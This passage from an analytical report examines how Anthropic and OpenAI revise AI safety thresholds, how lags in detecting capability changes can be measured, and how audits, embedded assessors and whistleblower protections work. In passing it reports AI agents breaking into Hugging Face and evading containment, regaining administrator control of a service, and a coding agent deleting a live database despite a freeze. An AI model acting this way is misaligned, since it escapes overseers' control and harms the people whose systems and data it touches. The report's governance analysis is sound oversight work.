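The rewrite also ended a larger commitment. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

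For automated research, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go much further than its own plan. It recommends that developers whose models can automate research make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It also suggests security good enough to resist most operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical development work, assess alignment systematically and get better at trying to break its own safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of the level of safety it recommends. The gap is much smaller for known biological and chemical weapons, where the company expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

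Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which it called a collective action problem. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection applies even if the new policy is better. People plan around a commitment because they expect it to hold when it becomes inconvenient, and a company that abandons one makes its next commitment less believable.

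Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

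Karnofsky is right that the promise, as written, was never unconditional. But Anthropic benefited from appearing bound by it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei does not name the pause commitment, so it is unclear how many of them relied on it, but the account does support the general point that people make career decisions because of such practices.

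The two writers also disagreed about Risk Reports, which cannot block a release whatever they conclude. Karnofsky saw this as an advantage, because staff have less reason to soften a report that can't stop a launch. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that the reports are more likely to be honest as a result. Mowshowitz's main concern is whether readers trust the other parts of the company's process to act on the reports.

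Experience so far supports both sides. The August report's disclosure of the missing biological-weapons classifiers fits Karnofsky's view. Outside criticism has had less visible effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to stop or change anything in response.

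Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it to. Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had postponed the model to develop new protections. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Defenders can cite this as evidence that Anthropic does not need a binding commitment, but critics can reply that without one, its leaders remain free not to delay the next model.

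GovAI also notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. An influential company that loosens its policy may therefore change what legislators consider normal practice.

### What counts as automated research

The research threshold in version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubled the pace at which capabilities improved or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, from April 2026.

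Doubling the rate of progress is the harder condition to meet, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic described this on its website as a minor clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The policy's own log records "some substantive changes" intended to match the company's original meaning. Both descriptions may be sincere, but anyone who had read the sentence the other way would have expected the threshold to apply earlier.

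Version 3.4 settled another case in July. AI doubling the rate of progress is not enough to meet the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the earlier record, set without much help from AI. Suppose that record was ninefold a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so people working without AI would manage only threefold a year, but AI tools keep the total at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also give 3 × 3 = 9, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because progress is no faster than the earlier record.

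Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, which then speeds up that work further. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. This reasoning is coherent, but if the other sources of progress recovered while AI still doubled the rate, growth would jump from ninefold to 81-fold, and the threshold would have given no warning unless Anthropic had forecast the recovery.

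The definition mattered because Anthropic was already close to the threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the August Risk Report's coverage date. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, while the threshold requires 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The public evidence does not show whether the previous wording would have led to a different answer.

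On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The definition allows this because it covers progress that the company will "observe or expect". Including forecasts is good design, since test results confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner also reports that METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

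It is also unclear whether Anthropic's duty to obtain outside reviews has started. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic regards the threshold as met, but a day before the filing it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for a section on the company's account of this threat.

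Anthropic has not rewritten the threshold since the announcement. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI originally said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it changed that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new version of its Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each remaining level leads to specific commitments. Dropping levels that lead to no action is a sensible simplification.

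The change to the release rule matters more. Under the old rule, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards rated Medium or lower on its own scale. It can now release a model rated High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the more sensible structure but objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI needed the new rule three months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

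OpenAI also adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through rules for model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and three other subjects became research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

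Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but a risk can be serious even if nobody has a good test for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on long tasks and got around the controls meant to contain them, which are largely behaviours that OpenAI had left in the research categories.

The breach and the early results for Astra led to the current rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. That day, OpenAI promised a broader approach that would cover training as well as deployment, but did not provide a draft or a date. It rated Astra under the existing framework on 1 September. On 28 September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and in November it described its safeguards for each stage of a model's life without issuing a new version of the framework.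 The April 2025 version therefore appears to remain in force.

For now, OpenAI's practice is stricter than its written framework, which is better than the reverse. But the company can abandon a safeguard described only in a blog post without amending any policy, and critics would then have no old and new versions of the policy to compare.

### How competition loosens thresholds

Even a company that believes in its thresholds has a competitive reason to weaken them. If it alone adds expensive safeguards, it bears the full cost, while its rivals' similar models still pose much of the danger.

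OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune pointed out that, under this provision, OpenAI could consider releasing even a model with critical risk.

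These conditions are better than a silent change, but they don't prevent safeguards from weakening gradually. Suppose five developers loosen their safeguards one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5%, which it considers negligible. Together they raise it by 1.05^5 − 1, or about 28%. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor also does little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

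Anthropic's policy contains competitor commitments that work in the opposite direction, by requiring more caution in certain situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
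- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one. Under the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, must approve any Risk Report in which comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision to proceed.

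The burden of proof also favours continuing. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits it will often lack enough information to know. An organisation that copies these commitments could reverse the default and delay unless it had good evidence that a rival was close and poorly protected.

Both companies now want limits that apply to everyone. Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with audits and outside evaluators embedded in companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to pace progress together, backed by government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. The document doesn't set a limit, but OpenAI has promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon."

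A shared limit that outsiders could verify would remove much of the competitive reason for loosening thresholds, and no company could revise it alone. But until other developers agree to such a limit, calling for one doesn't commit a developer to anything. Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators and its six-week delay are more informative than such a call because the company has already accepted those burdens.

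### Testing whether a revision is honest

The questions below can help a board member, regulator or critic judge a change to a threshold. Only some are based on existing practice.

| Question | Good answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the change come before there was evidence of a crossing? | Yes, or the old text still applies to models already in testing | Inference from the timing of Anthropic's changes in 2026 |
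| What would the old text have required of current models? | The company publishes ratings under both versions and explains any difference | Adapted from the duck programme, which simulated a new closure threshold against the old rule |
| Who approved it? | People who do not run research or launches, with the reasons on record | Anthropic's policy for board approval and a public log; the independence requirement draws on the expert survey's warning about conflicts of interest |
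| Is loosening harder than tightening? | Loosening needs more evidence, more approval or a waiting period | OpenAI's conditions for responding to a competitor; extending them to all loosening is an inference |

The timing of Anthropic's 2024 and March 2025 changes raises little suspicion, because the company had not reported difficulty ruling out that a model had crossed the thresholds concerned. The timing of version 3.0 is more suspicious, because it came two weeks after Anthropic had reported that difficulty. A late change doesn't prove bad faith, though. Companies often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close enough for the wording to matter, and the person who finds the flaw may have been trying to apply the threshold.

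Publishing ratings under both versions deals with this better than guessing at motives. In August, Anthropic could have stated whether its models had crossed the research threshold under both the earlier wording and the wording introduced in version 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, where this comparison would fit naturally.

Anthropic's approval process is fairly good. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. But it can publish on that same day, which leaves outsiders no time to object. The procedure is also the same for loosening and tightening.

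Anthropic goes a little further with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to achieve it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company completes or meaningfully modifies. Other companies could keep the same kind of archive for thresholds.

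An organisation could let its risk officer tighten a threshold immediately, but require board approval and 60 days' public notice to loosen one. The old threshold would continue to apply to any model that had already entered testing. The 60-day period is a suggestion, and no developer uses this rule. A threshold that is plainly too strict would stay in force two months longer than it should, but that is tolerable as long as the threshold can eventually be loosened.

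The rule should also cover clarifications, since Anthropic made two of its most consequential changes to the research threshold as clarifications. The organisation should treat a clarification as a loosening if there is a realistic case in which a model would have crossed the old threshold, on a reasonable reading, but would not cross the new one.

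## Checking that the process keeps up

An organisation can write good thresholds and revise them honestly, but still apply them months late. It has to measure its own delays to find out whether this is happening.

### Three lags to measure

All three lags start on the day a capability changes, and each ends at a different point:

- **Detection lag** ends when somebody with the authority to act learns of the change.
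- **Classification lag** ends when the organisation gives the model a rating that fits.
- **Safeguard lag** ends when the safeguards for that rating work everywhere the model runs.

Safeguard lag can be shorter than classification lag if a company takes precautions before it settles the rating, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also be much longer, as when Anthropic went about 11 months without biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations.

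A company usually can't tell the exact day a capability changed, but it can work out a range. Suppose a model fails a test on 1 March and passes it on 1 April, and the person responsible hears about it on 5 April. The detection lag is then between 4 and 35 days. The company should report both figures, since it would otherwise be tempted to publish only the shorter one.

### What the public dates allow

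OpenAI has published enough dates to calculate some of the lags for the Hugging Face breach and for Astra. The table counts the breach lags from 26 May, the date of the first known bypass of the internet restrictions, and the Astra lags from 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

| Measure | Hugging Face, from 26 May | Astra, from 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 55 days, until OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | Unknown |
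| Classification lag | Unknown | 26 days, until the Critical rating |
| Safeguard lag | 55 days to the first containment measures, 64 to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint | 1 day to the notice of restrictions, 28 to release with the full safeguards |

At METR's current pace, 55 days is about half the time in which AI agents double the length of task they can complete.

The Hugging Face detection lag depends on whose detection counts. It was close to zero for one internal team, which saw forbidden internet access in late May. The lag could also be longer than 55 days. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 7 May as the start of a training run whose agents soon began attacking an internal service. If the ability to break out emerged early in that run, the lag was up to 74 days.

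No public record shows whether or when OpenAI changed the rating of the research model behind most of the breach. For Astra, the most important missing date is that of the last test that showed the model clearly below Critical. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the detection lag. The other Astra figures probably understate the true lags, because the model must have had the ability before the tests revealed it. OpenAI has also not published when each Astra safeguard started working.

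One earlier clue came on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents running on another internal model used material left over from earlier attacks to regain administrator control of a company service. That model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Astra itself was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A related model's behaviour doesn't prove that Astra was already Critical, but it was a good reason to test Astra immediately. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra 18 days later.

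An organisation should use its measured lags, not its planned deadlines, when it sets its alert thresholds.

But lag records include only the changes that somebody eventually noticed, so a company that never looks for changes will have no lags to report.

### Two tests a company can run on itself

In a replay, a company runs its current tests on its past models and records which of its current triggers would have fired, and when. It then compares those dates with when it would have needed the safeguards.

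Suppose a company's last three models had time horizons of 5, 12 and 27 hours, so only the third would have triggered the 17-hour alert. At the current pace, the 40-hour threshold is then about two months away, but the company needs three and a half months to judge the results and build safeguards. The company applied the formula correctly, but because the models improved in jumps, the safeguards would arrive about six weeks late. An alert at 10 hours would have fired for the second model and left enough time.

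The company should run each old model twice, once with the prompts and tools that testers had at the time and once with the best ones available today. The difference shows how much the original testers missed because of weak elicitation.

Hindsight can make a replay of past incidents look too successful, since triggers written after the Hugging Face breach, for example, will catch that breach. The company should therefore withhold some past incidents from the people who write the triggers and use only those for the replay. Even a perfect result is weak evidence if the replay uses few incidents. If the triggers catch all 10 incidents, they could still be missing up to 26% of such events, because triggers with that miss rate would catch all 10 about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

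A replay tests the triggers but not the people who respond to them, so a company also needs an unannounced exercise in which a trigger fires. The organiser, who might be a board member or the head of audit, sends a realistic test result through the normal channels at an awkward time, such as a Friday evening when the trigger's owner is on leave. Observers record how long it takes for someone to acknowledge the result, the deputy to decide and the restriction to take effect. Staff apply the restriction to a test copy of the system so that customers don't lose service, and the organiser ends the exercise at once if a real alert arrives.

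The exercise should use ambiguous evidence, like the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A faster alarm would not have changed that advice. An exercise with similar evidence would show whether staff would now decide differently.

Exercises take time and goodwill, so two a year may be enough. They also make caution look easier than it is, because people who suspect a drill know that stopping a model will not delay a launch. The company should compare exercise results with its response times for real alerts.

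### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers drafted the scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

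The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others already have.

The frameworks did worst on new risks. None of the 12 scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list, and nine scored 10% or less for watching for new risks after deployment.

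The results varied more on keeping up with change. Anthropic scored 100% for testing frequency because it had set both a time limit and a compute trigger, but seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation requiring fewer resources.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. For example, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

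The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company could also score well for having a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this conflict of interest.

Some of the scores are already out of date. The team rescored frameworks that changed during the assessment, but Anthropic's version 3.0 came too late to be included, so Anthropic's 100% for testing frequency is for a schedule it has since replaced. SaferAI does not appear to have rescored Anthropic's framework since then, or Google DeepMind's after its April 2026 update. OpenAI's score is still relevant because its April 2025 framework appears to remain in force.

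### How internal audit would work

Internal auditors can check whether a company follows its framework. They work for the company but report directly to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Listed companies and banks commonly have them, but seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits at three levels. Auditors can examine a model, for instance by checking whether a dangerous-capability test reflects the model's real behaviour. They can examine the systems around it, such as monitoring, access controls and incident response. They can also examine governance, including who makes decisions, how warnings reach those people and who can override a safeguard. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they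 cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest.

Audits of systems and governance are the most useful for finding lag. An auditor could check that the required safeguards are running on every workload in the company's full list. That check might have found the unmonitored tests at OpenAI and the unfiltered contractor conversations at Anthropic. An auditor could also choose an old alert, trace it from person to person through the original records, and recalculate each lag without relying on the managers' figures.

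Auditors lose their independence if they audit their own work. They can report that a trigger fires too late, but somebody else should write the new one. It also helps if the board, not the chief executive, appoints the head of audit, sets that person's pay and approves any dismissal. Even then, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Auditors may also lack specialist expertise. An internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists and give each of them access only to the sensitive information they need.

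The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets each company decide who does the assessment.

The usual annual audit plan is too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, there would be roughly three releases a year, and a plan fixed in January would be out of date after the first. Under a rolling plan, auditors keep a ranked list of subjects to audit, commit only to the next few months of work, and rerank the list whenever the risks change. For example, if a model's risk rating goes up, its new safeguards could move to the top.

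Under a rolling plan, managers can put off an awkward audit indefinitely by proposing more urgent subjects. The board can prevent this by setting a limit, such as 12 months, on how long any important subject may wait.

### Outside assessors and auditors

Outsiders depend on the company for access and often for permission to publish, although their careers don't depend on it in the way its staff's do. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post it published.

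Timing also limits what outsiders can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened during development.

OpenAI's embedded assessors, who began work under agreements announced on 16 November, can look further back. Each organisation has a different task:

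- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether such attempts would be visible in the models' reasoning.
- METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It also expects to test the monitors themselves.
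- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which give Apollo more freedom than METR had in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose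 the refusal.

Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

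The missing messages matter for measuring lag because they are often the best record of who knew what and when. Without them, an assessor can still judge whether a monitor works, but will find it harder to discover that staff ignored its reports.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. But it should have a fixed limit, or the company could postpone publication of an embarrassing finding for as long as it took to fix the problem.

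Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of some Risk Reports and for a yearly review of the company's compliance with its own procedures. METR examined the company's reasoning in its review of the August Risk Report. A compliance review can show that a report came out on time, but a company could pass one even if all its triggers were set too high.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start without a common standard. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If other companies can also meet their commitments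 with short pilots whose scope they negotiate themselves, the accord may add little.

### Who loses when a rating rises

Ignorance causes some of the lag, but incentives cause much of it, as they did in conservation agencies. When a model's rating goes up, the product team loses revenue while it waits for safeguards. Researchers lose computing power to monitoring and may have to move their work to a more secure environment. Customers lose time when safeguards interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra's safeguards could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while the task would stop for developers who connect to the model through their own software.

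All these groups have a reason to ask for one more test, and the person who wants to raise the rating has to argue with them.

A company can change some of these incentives:

- Pay for monitoring and secure computing from a central budget, so that a research team does not lose resources when its model's rating rises.
- Move launch targets and the bonuses tied to them by the length of any safety delay.
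- Judge evaluators by how accurate their predictions were, so that they gain nothing by raising or lowering ratings needlessly.
- Hold the executives who run research and products responsible for the three lags.

Executives with a lag target may try to meet it by measuring from a later date, such as the day a committee met instead of the day an engineer first reported a problem. Auditors should therefore calculate the lags from the original records. These measures are suggestions based on the causes of delay, and there is no public evidence yet of how well they work in an AI company.

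### Protecting people who raise concerns

Better budgets and bonuses do not help people who expect to be fired for raising concerns. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about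 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs to protect some information, such as security details that would help an attacker, and working on safety does not entitle someone to disclose it. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to an assessor, because they may not know exactly what they are allowed to share.

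The new pilot's rules could add to that hesitation. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee who wants to report a problem that managers are ignoring may have to let the company know first.

California's SB 53 offers some protection to staff who work on the most serious safety risks at large frontier developers. Developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. They may not retaliate against these staff for making protected disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Private evaluators such as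 METR are not on that list, so the law's protection is weakest for the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI dispute.

A quarter is also most of a doubling time, so an organisation should send urgent reports to a board member or the head of audit the same day and require a written answer within two weeks. It should give staff a short written list of what they may tell outside assessors without asking permission. A board committee with no role in the dispute should review the evidence before the organisation dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern. This review would still allow a justified dismissal, but it would make an unjustified one harder and give other staff more reason to believe the organisation's explanation.

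### Matching the checks to the causes of inertia

| Cause of inertia | Most useful checks | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the change | Replays, audits of monitoring coverage, embedded assessors | Find every danger that nobody has thought to test for |
| A warning does not reach the person who can act | Lag records, unannounced exercises, governance audits | Make that person act |
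| The written policy is vague or out of date | Outside scoring of frameworks, replays | Show whether staff follow the policy |
| People lose time or money when a rating rises | Central budgets, adjusted targets, published outside audits | Remove the company's own interest in an early release |
| Staff are afraid to speak | Anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, clear rules on talking to assessors | Help if nobody investigates the reports |

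The company's interest in an early release is the hardest cause to address. Internal auditors can tell the board about a delay, and outside assessors can sometimes tell the public, but neither group can stop a training run or a release under the arrangements described here. Their findings have more force if the company has already agreed to a default, such as not widening access until it has responded in writing to any serious finding from an auditor.

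A company that cannot introduce everything at once could start with the lag records and the reporting channel, which are cheap and do not need specialist staff. It could then test both with an unannounced exercise within the first few months.

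## Setting up the process in an organisation that uses other companies' models

A deployer can use most of the same process, but it has much less information than a developer. It cannot test a model during training or see the supplier's internal alerts. It usually learns about a new version when the supplier announces it, and sometimes it does not learn about it at all. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) cites a study that measured how the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023, while OpenAI provided no transparency about the updates.

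A deployer controls much of its own risk because it chooses what to use the model for, which data the model can see and what the model has permission to do. In July 2025, news reports said that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Removing that access would have prevented the deletion whichever model the agent ran on.

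### What bank supervisors now advise

Banks are a useful precedent because they often buy models from vendors who keep the inner workings secret. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Descriptions of bank practice often cite the 2011 US guidance SR 11-7, but regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents that regulators withdrew at the same time. Anyone who copies a bank's process should therefore check whether it predates the change.

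The Federal Reserve published the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other regulators. Under it, a bank generally validates a model before first use by assessing its reliability and limits. The bank then monitors whether the model still performs as expected as products, customers and markets change, and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank urgently needs an unvalidated model, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The bank also needs to validate models it buys from vendors.

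The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. A reviewer who can only comment on a report does not have enough standing.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. More importantly for deployers, it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover most chat assistants and agents. Banks have to work out controls for these systems from their general risk practices. The regulators planned to ask for information on the subject, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency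 (OCC), which supervises national banks.

On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. (The US administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The framework imposes no requirements on banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it suggests what examiners may ask about.

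Some critics think the bank approach cannot work for agents. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that the approach assumes a validated model will keep giving consistent outputs for consistent inputs until the next validation. An agent that keeps learning, or that its maker regularly retrains, is designed to change between validations, so the validation report may no longer describe the system in use.

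This is a strong argument against validating once a year and doing little in between, but a weaker one against the April guidance, which bases the frequency of validation partly on how often and how much a model changes. A deployer can also restore some stability by staying on a fixed version of a model, if the supplier offers one. Even then, the service as a whole can change when customers ask new kinds of question or somebody connects a new tool.

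Aldridge and Krawciw offer little field evidence for their design. They demonstrate its drift monitors on synthetic data. In their LinkedIn poll, 88% of finance professionals reported having no working governance framework for agents, but the respondents were self-selected. Their check of regulatory filings is more informative. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 also disclosed a formal policy for governing it, though others may have had one without mentioning it.

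### List every use and classify it

The list needs one row for each use, not each model. Each row should record the purpose, the owner, the supplier and model version, the data, the permissions, who relies on the output, and the fallback. The list should include AI features that suppliers have added to the organisation's existing software, and tools that staff signed up for themselves.

An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, suggests a good test of such a list. The bank passes if it can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first", and naming a committee or department doesn't count.

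Recording the model version lets the organisation find every use that a supplier's update affects. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because models that share data or assumptions can go wrong together. For example, ten minor uses of the same supplier's model could all fail at once.

In its November framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) also asks public bodies to consider how sensitive the sector is and whether an error can be reversed.

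The following scheme is a suggestion that combines these ideas.

| Worst plausible result | A person approves each output | The system acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to correct | Low | Medium |
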